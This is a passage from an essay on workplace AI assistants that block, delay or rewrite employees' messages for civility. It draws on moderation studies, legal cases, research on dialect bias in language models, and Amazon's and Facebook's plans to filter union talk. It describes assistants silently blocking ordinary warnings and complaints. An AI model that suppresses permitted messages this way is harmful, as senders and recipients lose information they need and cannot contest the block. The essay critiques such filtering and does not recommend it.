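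Some administrators have written such rules for bad language. EntilZha (2018), in *Exchange Online Rules (Reject but allow message to be delivered)*, described one that added "Vulgarity" to the subject line of messages containing listed words but still delivered them. The list included "balls", which caused many false alarms, but no messages were lost because the rule only labelled them.

### Friday under a silent block

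Suppose the engineer sends the message on Wednesday and a rule silently deletes it. The engineer still sees it in the Sent folder. When no reply comes, they assume the colleague is sulking or quietly running the tests. The colleague never saw the message, so the code ships on Friday and payments go down. The engineer says they told the colleague on Wednesday, the colleague denies it, and both are being honest.

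This is worse than if the engineer had never written, because the engineer now thinks the colleague has the warning and has less reason to try again on Thursday. The colleague loses two days in which to run the tests, and may get the blame for ignoring a message that never came. If the assistant had told the engineer that it had blocked the message, the engineer would have lost only a few minutes. They could have deleted "careless", walked over to the colleague's desk or phoned whoever was in charge of the release.

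Warnings can also get lost without any filter. *Data Protection*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how attackers stole personal data from the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017. That March, a government team alerted companies to a flaw in some widely used web software. Equifax officials said they circulated the notice among their systems administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, and the people responsible for fixing the flaw never received it. The theft began in May and lasted about 76 days. The lost notice wasn't the only cause, because a scan had also missed the flaw.

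Social networks have a reason to hide messages secretly that employers mostly lack. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) describes "shadowbanning", in which a platform hides a user's posts from everyone else without telling the user. Platforms do this when they expect the user to get round an open ban, for example by creating a new account. An employee usually has one work account, which the employer controls. The engineer would most likely get round a block by telling the colleague about Friday in person, which the employer should welcome.

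### Hidden posts on Nextdoor and Facebook

In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) tested whether hiding harsh messages makes people write fewer of them, as an employer might hope. They ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network where neighbours use their real names. Each trial had 100,000 members, half with a filter and half without. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers controlled the analysis.

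The 2022 trial hid comments in discussion threads, but only after a member had reported them as hurtful or harmful and a program had predicted that moderators would vote to remove them. Members could switch to "All Comments", but did so in under 1% of the cases where the option appeared. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, probably because many people had read them before anyone reported them.

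In the later trial, which began in November 2023, a program scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as members wrote them, without waiting for reports. The filter hid anything that scored at least 0.70 out of 1. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

Neither filter significantly changed what people wrote, including how many offensive posts and comments they created. Members visited the site about as often as before. Grüning and Katsaros argue that, given the 95% fall, a weak filter can't explain why people's writing didn't change significantly.

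The absolute numbers make this less convincing. In the 2022 trial, members with the filter viewed an average of 2.07 offensive comments over 30 days, against 2.35 without it. In the later trial, the filter cut average views over 60 days from 0.085 to 0.004 for offensive posts and from 0.24 to 0.07 for offensive comments. Each filter therefore prevented about one view of an offensive item for every four members. The trials defined "offensive" differently, so the comparison is rough, but such a small change in what people read would hardly transform how they write.

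The trials also assigned the filter to readers, so members who had it couldn't see offensive posts, whichever group the writer was in. The results therefore show whether people write differently when they see less rudeness, but not whether they write differently when a platform hides their own posts.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) comes closer to that question, using 412 million Facebook comments by American adults. Facebook used a program to score comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from the default view. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned its author, and it also blocked repeat offenders from posting for 24 hours. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so comparing what their authors did next is almost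 like running an experiment.

After Facebook deleted a first-time offender's comment, it hid or deleted an average of 0.12 fewer further comments by that person in the following week. The average for people just below the deletion threshold was 0.23, so deletion roughly halved violations. First-time offenders also wrote 4.6 fewer comments that week, from a base of about 13. They were commenting at close to their old rate within a month, but the drop in violations lasted. Hiding comments had no significant effect on violations or on how many comments people wrote.

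Grüning and Katsaros think notice is the most straightforward explanation, since people can't respond to a decision they don't know about. This is plausible, but deletion also differed from hiding in other ways. It removed the comment completely, applied to comments with higher scores and came with the prospect of suspension. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced violations by other participants, who got no warning and saw no trace of the deleted comment. They may have had less to react to. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that filtering with notice still needs a direct test.

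A notice can also discourage people from writing at all. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied 11.8 million removals that Reddit moderators explained to the user. Users were most likely to keep posting within the rules after a notice from a bot, and most likely to cut back sharply after one from an anonymous team account. The type of account may not have caused the difference, since moderators may leave simpler violations to bots. But an engineer who gets an unsigned notice from "the company" might decide not to report the next untested merge.

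None of this happened in a workplace, and Facebook's program looked for incitement to violence, not words like "careless", so an employer can't conclude from it that notices will make staff more polite. Whether or not they do, the best reason to notify the engineer is that they need to know nobody has warned the colleague about Friday.

### Lost warnings and lost evidence

Even when an assistant tells the sender that it has blocked a message, a warning can be lost if the sender gives up. Urgent warnings are especially likely to trigger a civility filter, because people often write them when they are angry that nobody has listened.

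In January 2003, foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, asked for photographs of the damage, but managers decided not to get them. In an email reproduced in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Rocha then called the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and warned of "potentially grave hazards". He showed a printed copy to a colleague but never sent the email, and later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

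No software stopped Rocha's email, but it combined a rebuke with a warning, as the engineer's message does, so a filter that blocked the rebuke would have blocked the warning too. Sending it might have changed nothing, because Rocha had already asked for photographs in milder terms. In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011), Rocha lists emails so equivocal that they confused their readers, but also the response "I can't work with an angry person." Neither vague nor angry warnings worked. A civility filter would have stopped only the angry ones, so managers would still have received the warnings that confused them.

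A program that judges tone may also flag a whistleblower's message, such as "The director is lying to the safety inspectors", as a personal attack. If the program forwards the message to the sender's manager for approval, that manager may be the person accused, or a friend of theirs. An employer can also block messages for its own convenience, as critics feared when Amazon planned a word filter for an internal chat app.

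Blocking can also destroy evidence of harassment. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) studied content creators who pin abusive comments where everyone can see them instead of deleting them. One advantage of pinning is that it preserves the comment as documentation. The study also cites an experiment by Sasse and Grossklags, in which people thought it less fair to delete sexist content silently than to leave it visible and answer it. Employees shouldn't have to display or even read the abuse they receive. But if their employer silently deletes it, they may never learn that a colleague has sent them twenty abusive messages, and they can't show anyone else the pattern.

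A filter can destroy the evidence of its mistakes. The ruling in *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2017) concerned a law firm that had set its email system to permanently delete suspected spam without notifying anyone. A consultant had warned that the filter was unreliable. In 2014, a court emailed the firm an order requiring its client to pay legal fees. The firm said it didn't see the order until the deadline to appeal had passed. The filter had probably deleted it, but nobody could be sure, because the firm kept no email logs or backups.

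In Exchange, too, an administrator can stop a rule from leaving an entry in the message log. If the rule also deletes messages without notifying anyone, the engineer and the colleague might never find out why they remember Wednesday differently.

### What the law says

The Florida court refused to reopen the time for an appeal. It held that the firm's "conscious decision to use a defective email system" wasn't an excusable mistake. The ruling concerned missed court deadlines, so it doesn't oblige employers to keep every message. But it shows that an organisation can't necessarily escape the consequences of a lost message by blaming its filter.

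US law is stricter once people can see a lawsuit coming. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic evidence that someone should have preserved is lost because they didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and it can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the person meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to the person who lost it. A company that expects a harassment claim would therefore take a serious risk if it let a filter keep deleting messages between the employees involved.

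In *Bailey v. San Francisco District Attorney's Office* (July 2024), a Black employee alleged that a co-worker had once called her a racial slur and, according to Seyfarth's *Single Use of Racial Slur May Constitute Harassment* (2024), that a human resources manager had obstructed her formal complaint. The California Supreme Court held that a single slur could be severe enough to count as harassment. It also held that she might have a retaliation claim over the manager's attempt to block her complaint, according to At the Lectern's *One-time workplace racial slur might be actionable* (2024).

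A complaint like Bailey's may need to quote the slur, so a filter that blocks the word could block the complaint. An accidental block probably wouldn't be retaliation, which means punishing someone for complaining. A manager who found the complaint in quarantine and deliberately left it there would be much closer to what Bailey alleged.

In Germany, secretly blocking messages can be a crime. Schmid's *CyLaw-Report IV* (2008) identifies a decision by the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe on 10 January 2005 as apparently the first on email filtering. According to c't's *Strafbares Unterdrücken von E-Mail* (2005), the decision means that people who run company or university email systems can break the law by suppressing mail from unwelcome senders without the recipients' knowledge and consent. More recent guidance, *Strafbarkeitsrisiken bei E Mail Schutzmassnahmen*, questions how courts will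 apply that offence to email, but points to a separate offence of unlawfully deleting or suppressing data. Under the Karlsruhe court's approach, a filter is legally much safer if the recipient chose it than if they don't know about it.

### Delays and reviewers

A delay seems like a compromise because the colleague eventually gets the whole message. If an employer imposes one, it needs the same override as the engineer's own rule for late-night messages, since the assistant may not know about a deadline. The engineer also has to be able to see that the message is waiting.

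A human reviewer can recognise a joke or quotation that software misreads, but has to read a private message to do so and may be asleep or on holiday. A manager who returns on Monday to find the engineer's message awaiting approval is too late to change what happened on Friday. Exchange sensibly delivers a message without approval if it has no manager on record for the sender. An employer could also have messages delivered if nobody reviews them within, say, half an hour.

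That would be wrong for a message that could seriously hurt its reader. Only such messages can justify blocking, and "careless" isn't one of them.

### When a block is justified

Slurs make the best case for an automatic block. Reading a slur can do harm, and the word contains no information the recipient needs for their job. A pause won't stop a sender who used the slur deliberately. The recipient could set up their own filter, but only if they expected the abuse. If the engineer's message contained a slur, the assistant could refuse to deliver it and tell the engineer to remove the word. The engineer could then resend the warning about Friday within seconds.

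This block shouldn't apply to messages to human resources, a union representative or anyone else who handles complaints, because employees must be able to quote what someone called them. The employer should also keep each blocked message, which Exchange can already attach in full to an incident report. Someone trained to handle complaints can then tell the intended recipient what happened and let them decide whether to read the message.

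Threats seem even more serious, but blocking them can be more dangerous. If the engineer writes "I know where you park", the colleague needs to know before going to the car park. Silently blocking the message would be reckless, and the colleague's own filter could also leave them unaware of the threat. Holding the message makes sense only if a person reviews it at once, warns the colleague and arranges protection. If nobody is available to do that, the colleague is safer receiving the message.

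In the last case, the engineer keeps sending the colleague personal messages after the colleague has asked them to stop. The colleague's own filter can do most of what a block could do. The colleague knows what it hides, can keep the messages as evidence and can switch it off. An employer needs to step in only if the engineer gets round the filter, for example by using group chats or other people's accounts. The employer can then ask the colleague what they want and impose an open block.

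But the two still work on the same code, and a real warning about payments might follow the engineer's next personal message. Whoever sets up the block should therefore tell the engineer that direct messages no longer reach the colleague, and name someone else who will read urgent warnings.

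## Whose standard of civility the assistant applies

An assistant can start from a list of words to block slurs, but it has to judge tone to find ordinary incivility. Those judgments will often be wrong, even if the assistant seems accurate in tests.

Suppose 100 employees each send 20 messages a day. In a five-day week they send 10,000, of which 1% are uncivil. A detector catches 90% of the uncivil messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

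- 100 messages are uncivil, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 messages are acceptable, and the detector flags 495 of them.
- The detector flags 585 messages in total, and 90 ÷ 585 is about 15%.

So only about 15% of the flags are right. That share depends heavily on how common incivility is (the base rate). The table shows how the share changes with the base rate for the same detector.

| Share of the 10,000 messages that are uncivil | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
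|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The bottom row resembles the test on programmers' Slack comments, about half of which were offensive. A vendor could test its detector on a similar collection, truthfully report that 95% of its flags were correct, and then sell it to an office where 15% of its flags would be correct.

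If the detector caught all 100 uncivil messages, the share of its flags that were correct would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it still caught 90 but wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable messages instead of 5%, that share would rise to 65%. A workplace detector should therefore flag messages cautiously, even if it misses some uncivil ones.

The same detector could be accurate enough for suggestions and far too inaccurate for blocking, because the harm from a false flag depends on what the assistant does next. If it makes a suggestion that takes five seconds to dismiss, 495 false flags take up about 41 minutes a week across the whole company, although people may also stop reading the suggestions. If it rewrites flagged messages without approval, it alters 495 acceptable messages to fix 90 rude ones, and some of the 495 will contain warnings. If it blocks flagged messages, each employee loses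 about one acceptable message a day.

### Who gets the false flags

One false flag a day is an average, and some people would get many more than others. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, using two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. The workers gave those labels more often to tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

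A program that Sap and colleagues trained on one collection learned the same pattern. It classed 46% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for the dialect (94.3% against 87.5%), so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. A public toxicity tool scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, at 95%.

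Part of the problem comes from the people who label the examples. Sap and colleagues asked new raters about 1,351 tweets. For tweets in the dialect, 42.5% of ratings marked the tweet as potentially offensive to someone. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told raters the dialect and asked them to consider what it suggested about the writer's race. Some raters may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the wording of the tweets was the same in both cases.

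*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A detector trained on their labels would wrongly flag more messages from Black employees and miss more of the abuse aimed at them. The same review reports that a widely used service scored the Twitter accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Friends can insult each other affectionately, and people can express contempt without using rude words.

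### Whether newer systems still do this

Recent language models still judge dialect harshly, although they are much better at many tasks than the programs of 2019. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. The texts came in pairs with the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English.

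| Question | Average change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models that showed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | 77 percentage points lower | 19 of 19 |
| Does it express anger? | 15 points higher | 19 of 19 |
| Is it toxic? | 9 points higher | 18 of 19 |

Törnberg tested toxicity and anger on only 20 pairs, and built the dialect versions by adding features from a list, so they may sound less natural than real messages. The question about professional tone used a separate set of 15 self-introductions. Even so, the gap for "professional" is so much larger than for toxicity or anger that an employer should be wary of telling an assistant to keep messages professional. The assistant could object to someone's grammar when nobody has been rude.

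In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion detection on real tweets. Black annotators fluent in African American English labelled the tweets that had many features of the dialect. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in these tweets as in the others. SpanEmo, a popular emotion-detection program, did so in 60% of them and 25% of the others. The tweets dated from 2010 to 2014, and only three people labelled the dialect-heavy ones. If a civility detector had the same 2.8-fold gap, an employee who wrote in the dialect would get nearly three false flags for every one a colleague got.

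Many speakers of African American English switch to standard English at work, which would reduce the number of false flags. But switching takes effort, and an assistant that flags people when they don't switch makes that effort harder to avoid.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which examined models that detect hate speech, provides some evidence on the other side. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the statements had the same wording for every group, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed for use among themselves, and the test included reclaimed slurs for only some groups.

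So a test can exaggerate bias if it contains harder examples for one group. But this test compared statements about different groups, not statements written in different dialects, so it doesn't explain away Törnberg's results. In the same test, another model, MiniMax, misclassified 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it. This kind of error would be a problem for employees who quote a slur in a complaint.

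The employer also shares responsibility for a biased detector's effects. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that one widely used model scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average, but argued that the more worrying harm comes from the threshold people set. A rule that holds every message above a certain score stops more messages from one group, even though it looks neutral. An employer that chose the threshold without checking whose messages would exceed it can't put all the blame on the vendor's model.

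### Rewrites that change the writer's voice

An assistant can also impose a standard when it rewrites a message that nobody would call rude. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on the openings of real tweets written in the dialect. All six rated a standard English continuation as more likely than one in the dialect. The results were more mixed when the models had to pick the better continuation. Phi-4 picked standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63% of the time. Expressions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for standard English.

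A similar preference could affect how an assistant edits messages, though that is a different task from continuing a tweet. If the engineer wrote "Ain't nobody ran the tests" and asked for a friendlier version, the assistant might correct the grammar too. Some people would welcome that and others would find it insulting, so the assistant should leave the dialect alone unless the engineer asks for it to be changed.

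The preference may partly come from training. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models often gave lower scores to African American Language and steered conversations towards mainstream white English, even when the user wrote in the dialect.

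#### Hedges and formality

Much subtler differences in wording can affect the help people get. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request twice, once with more of the features that linguists associate with women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and once with fewer.

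Four models answered both versions, and they tended to give plainer, less formal replies to the wording associated with women. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name made practically no difference, so a man who hedges would get the same kind of reply as a woman who hedges. The replies did not differ in politeness either. Copying the style of the request explained only part of the effect of wording.

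The differences were fairly small. On a formality measure based on parts of speech, GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 when the request used wording associated with women and 63.1 when it used wording associated with men. Some of the gap may come from awkwardly worded requests, since raters gave the women-associated versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism and the others 4.33. The models were also old by 2026 standards, and two of them were very small.

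Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, quoted Van Koevering as saying that an AI judge chose the replies to male-associated requests "most of the time". The paper's figures show a weaker preference. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of replies, none of them emails, and rated 67 pairs as tied on competence. It rated the reply to male-associated wording as more competent in 25 pairs and less competent in 11.

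A plainer message isn't necessarily worse, and it might be better for a warning about Friday. The harm depends on whether colleagues mistake formal language for competence, which Van Koevering and Field didn't test with human readers. They suggest training models to write for a document's audience instead of responding to the style of the request. The model would then base the engineer's message on what the colleague needs to understand, however hesitantly the engineer asks for help.

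#### Second-language and autistic writers

There is less evidence about people who write in a second language. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT often returns to standard American English even when a user asks for British English. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models associated text in Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than the same content in standard American English. The models didn't consistently do this with standard Nigerian English, which suggests that they respond to a variety's prestige as well as its origin.

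These findings concern established varieties of English. They don't show how often a civility detector would wrongly flag a learner who writes "You must run the tests" because they don't know a milder phrase. A vendor could find out by testing the detector on polite and impolite messages from second-language writers before selling it.

A rewrite can make an autistic person's message more cheerful than they intended. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) asked small models to rewrite Reddit sentences about autism in the voice of an autistic person and of a non-autistic person. Both kinds of rewrite raised the sentiment by about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most models produced nearly the same text for both voices, though some of these models failed at the task, for example by writing a heading and no sentence.

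Models can also misjudge ordinary self-description. According to *Beyond Keywords* (2025), several models often classed "autie" and "aspie" as offensive to autistic people even when autistic people used the words about themselves. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a finding that autistic people without language impairments communicate with each other as effectively as non-autistic people do. A blunt message between two autistic colleagues may therefore need no correction, although the assistant can help if either wants it.

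### One formal and empathetic style

The wider danger is that everyone's messages will start to sound alike. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players handle five awkward situations by writing emails as a human resources officer at a fictional company. In one, the player has to refuse a new engineer a private office without making the job less attractive. In another, two employees blame each other for missed deadlines. GPT-4o plays the recipients and determines whether each email has worked.

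Nguyen and colleagues analysed over 600 emails by people and language models. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while the people's varied much more. When models rewrote the human emails, they made them more formal and empathetic, and they changed the curt, casual ones most. One model, Qwen 3, couldn't write a curt and casual email on request until it was given examples.

The human emails succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 54% for the best model, Kimi K2. Rewriting usually improved the human emails, and some rewritten emails did better than emails the models wrote alone. These results may not justify an employer rewriting everything, because they mainly show what worked on one older model. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was the main judge and also played all of the recipients. Some other models' judgments differed from GPT-4o's on how much rewriting helped.

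Stronger models agreed with each other more about which emails had succeeded, but they still disagreed often. Their agreement reached about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In three of the five situations, stronger models also preferred more tactful emails. Nguyen and colleagues define tact as getting the message across without saying things that could cause trouble later. For example, they consider it tactless to remind the engineer of their higher salary when refusing them the office.

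By this definition, a message can be too soft to be tactful. In a situation about rehiring an engineer who had delayed a product launch, a very soft or apologetic tone counts as tactless because it plays down the mistake. By that standard, "I'm a bit worried" would be a tactless way to tell a colleague that payments will fail.

Shared standards would make assistants more predictable, but if one model misjudged an employee's style, competing models might misjudge it too. Törnberg similarly warns that switching models won't reliably remove the bias against dialect.

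The title *Moral Mazes* comes from the sociologist Robert Jackall's 1988 book about corporate managers. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the book as showing that managers learn to pass on bad news informally so that nobody is on record as having delivered it. An assistant that learned this kind of tact might advise the engineer not to put the warning about payments in writing.

### Respect, anger and tone policing

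The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun gives a good reason to have some standard of civility. In *The Virtue of Civility* (2000), Calhoun argues that being civil means communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. The engineer has to show respect in a way the colleague can recognise, not just feel it privately, and that takes shared conventions. "Please", for example, works only because people know what it means.

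If Calhoun is right, politeness is part of a message's meaning. A colleague who reads "careless" may learn that the engineer is annoyed and also wonder whether the engineer still respects them. But Calhoun's argument depends on both people sharing the same conventions. If they learned different ones, the engineer can intend respect and the colleague can miss it without either being at fault. An assistant that knows only one set of conventions will mistake respect expressed through the other for disrespect.

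Amia Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) argues that anger can be a fitting response to a wrong even if it makes the angry person's situation worse, so people should not always put anger aside when it does no good. In Srinivasan's view, anger is fitting if the wrong is real and the anger is in proportion to it. Victims of injustice may have to choose between expressing justified anger and protecting themselves, which Srinivasan considers a further injustice.

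Srinivasan writes mainly about serious wrongs such as racism, and skipping tests is much less serious. Still, the colleague has broken the team's practice three times and left the engineer to deal with the results, so some anger seems fair. An assistant may be right that the anger won't help, but that doesn't make the anger a mistake to correct.

Critics use the term "tone policing" for dismissing what people say because of how they say it. Suppose a Black engineer tells a manager, "You've given my project to someone else for the third time, and I'm sick of it." The assistant flags the tone, the manager replies that the message was unprofessional, and they never discuss the project. Freese (2026) observes in a short personal essay, *The reasonable person machine*, that what AI makes sound "reasonable" often resembles "the language institutions already prefer". The essay contains no data,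 but the dialect experiments support part of Freese's concern.

A private suggestion isn't tone policing if the sender can ignore it and the recipient still reads the complaint. Blocking the message is much closer to tone policing, because the recipient can't read the complaint until the sender changes its tone.

Defenders of civility can reasonably reply that the people rudeness hurts most are often junior or from minorities, as research on who experiences incivility suggests. A senior engineer can laugh off an insult or answer it, while a trainee may be afraid to. If a company has no standard, the most confident and powerful people will probably decide how colleagues speak to each other, and telling everyone else to tolerate it doesn't help the trainee.

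This reply justifies protecting people from contempt, but not requiring them to stay calm when they complain. A biased detector could miss abuse aimed at some people and also flag their objections to it. The assistant should therefore distinguish anger about what someone did from contempt for who they are. It should let "I'm angry that you skipped the tests again" through and flag "You're too stupid to work here". "It's careless" criticises the colleague's conduct, so the assistant should do no more than offer a suggestion.

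### Letting the team choose

Each team could set its own standard instead of using the vendor's. The engineer's team could write a few rules and mark fifty sample messages as acceptable or not, to guide the assistant. The team might decide that swearing about the code is fine but swearing at a colleague isn't. A team standard fits the definition of incivility as a breach of a workplace's norms, and it would stop the assistant from flagging jokes that everyone on the team enjoys.

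The team could also correct the assistant's mistakes. Nine people who each send 20 messages a day send 900 in a five-day week. At a 1% base rate, the detector from the start of this section would flag about eight of those messages correctly and 45 wrongly. If senders could mark a flag as wrong, the assistant might learn the team's habits within weeks. But senders could also mark their own insults as acceptable, so recipients should have a say too.

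The main weakness of a team's standard is that it may reflect only the majority's taste. If seven of the nine enjoy mock insults and two dread them, a vote gives the two a rule they dislike and makes it harder for them to complain. They may even vote for it, especially if they are new or the only women on the team. People from the same minority can disagree too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concerns communities whose members have different attitudes to reclaimed slurs. One member's approval of a slur doesn't mean that another is willing to read it.

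An anonymous vote would help, as would a new vote whenever somebody joins. But some protections shouldn't depend on a vote. The company can set a minimum that covers threats and slurs, and each person can choose stricter treatment for messages addressed to them. The seven can then keep insulting each other without including the other two. But the two can't use the same argument to stop a colleague from bluntly reporting a failed test, because the whole team needs that information.

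Messages between teams are harder to handle because the sender may not know the other team's rules. The assistant could name the rule and the people who chose it, for example, "The payments team asks people to criticise the code, not the person." The sender learns more from this than from "This may sound unprofessional", and knows whom to ask if the rule seems wrong.

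## The power of whoever controls the assistant

If the assistant names the people who chose a rule, the sender knows whom to ask, but those people may be free to ignore the question. In most companies the payments team wouldn't have the final say. The employer decides what the assistant may do to messages, using controls that the vendor built, and either can change what it does without consulting the engineer or the colleague.

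The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of subjection "domination", which means being under a power that can interfere at will and need not answer for it. He called the opposite condition "anti-power" in 1996 and renamed it "freedom as non-domination" a year later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tradition Pettit helped revive treats this independence from arbitrary power as the most important political value.

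In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit explained the idea with the ancient Roman example of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is fairly free as long as the master stays in a good mood. The Romans thought the slave wasn't free at all, because having a master makes a person unfree. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes republican freedom as being able to "look others squarely in the eye", without fear or deference.

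The comparison with an office is loose, since the engineer gets a salary and can resign. But a company that has only used its assistant to remove swear words could use it tomorrow to remove complaints. Employees who know this have a reason to consider how the company might react to what they write, even if it never removes a complaint.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries, the systems through which people now deal with each other, give those who design or deploy them power over the people they connect. Designers and deployers can make those people better or worse off, as an employer does by holding back the engineer's warning. The system also changes the balance of power between the people it connects. If an assistant softens what staff write to managers but not what managers write to staff, only the managers can be blunt. Over time,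 the system can also reshape wider social structures. In a company, people might stop putting complaints in writing.

### How a filter against rudeness came to cover complaints

In November 2021, senior Amazon executives discussed an internal social media program in which employees would praise each other in posts called Shout-Outs. The Intercept's *Leaked* describes the plan from internal documents and a source with direct knowledge. Dave Clark, who ran Amazon's worldwide consumer business, said the program's main goal was to stop people leaving by making them happier, and that the program should also raise productivity. Employees would earn virtual stars and badges for activities that "add direct business value".

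The executives also worried about "the dark side of social media". Clark wanted people to connect one to one, as on the dating app Bumble, rather than in a forum like Facebook. After the meeting, Amazon drew up a plan for an "auto bad word monitor" that would block any post containing a listed word. Managers would be able to suppress other posts they found inappropriate.

Besides slurs and swear words, The Intercept published 42 entries from the list. The table groups some of them by subject.

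| Subject | Entries on the list |
|---|---|
| Rudeness | "stupid", "trash", "this is dumb", "I hate" |
| Pay and organising | "union", "pay raise", "living wage", "petition", "coalition" |
| Working conditions | "restrooms", "robots", "rate" |
| Reporting a wrong | "harassment", "bullying", "grievance", "unfair", "favoritism" |
| Mild worry | "concerned", "this is concerning" |

The engineer's message would get past these entries because "careless" isn't one of them, but a politer version that began "I'm concerned that payments will go down" wouldn't get past them.

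Amazon disputed the report. Its spokesperson, Barbara Agrait, said the company hadn't approved the program, which might change significantly or never launch. If it did launch, she said, Amazon had "no plans" to screen many of the words The Intercept had asked about, and might screen only offensive or harassing ones, to protect its staff. The Intercept later changed its headline to emphasise that the app was still being planned. The list is therefore evidence of what somebody at Amazon prepared, not of anything that happened to an employee's post.

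One planning document helps explain why "pay raise" was on the same list as the swear words. It describes a concern about posts that would cause "negative sentiments among the viewers and the receivers", and a preference to "lean towards being restrictive". Even a polite post can cause negative feelings if it contains bad news, and a complaint nearly always does. Someone who only wanted a cheerful app could therefore add "unfair" and "grievance" to the list without meaning to silence anyone.

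That can't be the whole explanation, because "petition", "committee" and "unity" aren't negative words. It's hard to see why anyone would list them except to discourage employees from organising. The report appeared just after workers at a Staten Island warehouse had voted to form the first union at an Amazon site, and Amazon had spent $4.3 million on anti-union consultants in 2021. Both motives may have played a part, since different people can add words to a list for different reasons.

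A current assistant wouldn't need a list, so there would be no list for anyone to leak. If an employer told it to keep messages positive, it might hold back "We should all compare what the night shift earns", even though that message contains none of the 42 entries.

In June 2020, Facebook showed its own staff new features for Facebook Workplace, a chat and collaboration product that it sold to companies including Walmart and Starbucks. Workplace showed employees trending topics based on what their colleagues were posting, and one new feature would let administrators remove and block topics. The Intercept reported that the presentation covered the benefits of "content control" and gave "unionize" as an example of a topic employers might want to blacklist.

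Facebook employees protested in a flurry of internal posts, and the presentation came down the next day. Karandeep Anand, a product manager, apologised for the example, wrote that "censoring users is not the purpose of this feature", and blamed a lack of context rather than bad intent. A spokesperson said the example should never have been used, but such tools were useful for companies. Facebook withdrew its plans to release the feature while it considered what to do next.

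The feature acted on trending topics, so employees could presumably still have written "unionize" to each other, but they would have found it harder to discover that hundreds of colleagues were writing it too. A better example on the slide wouldn't have changed this, because any customer could still have entered "unionize".

### Whether good intentions are enough

The two cases suggest a general argument against leaving an assistant in anyone's unchecked control:

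1. An assistant can change or stop what colleagues say to each other.
2. The people affected often can't see this happen.
3. They can't effectively contest it.
4. Anyone who can interfere with other people in this way dominates them, even with good intentions.

So whoever controls the assistant dominates the colleagues who use it.

An employer's block clearly satisfies the first premise. A suggestion doesn't, as long as the engineer can ignore it and nobody records how often they do. Pettit's account complicates this, because it concerns what the controller could do. If an administrator could turn the suggestions into blocks at any time, the engineer is already dominated. But by that reasoning, administrators of company mail servers have dominated users for decades, since they could always delete a message. Assistants extend the reach of that power. A manager who wanted to stop complaints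 about pay once had to read everyone's mail or rely on a crude word list. An assistant can read every message, recognise a complaint in almost any wording and act before delivery.

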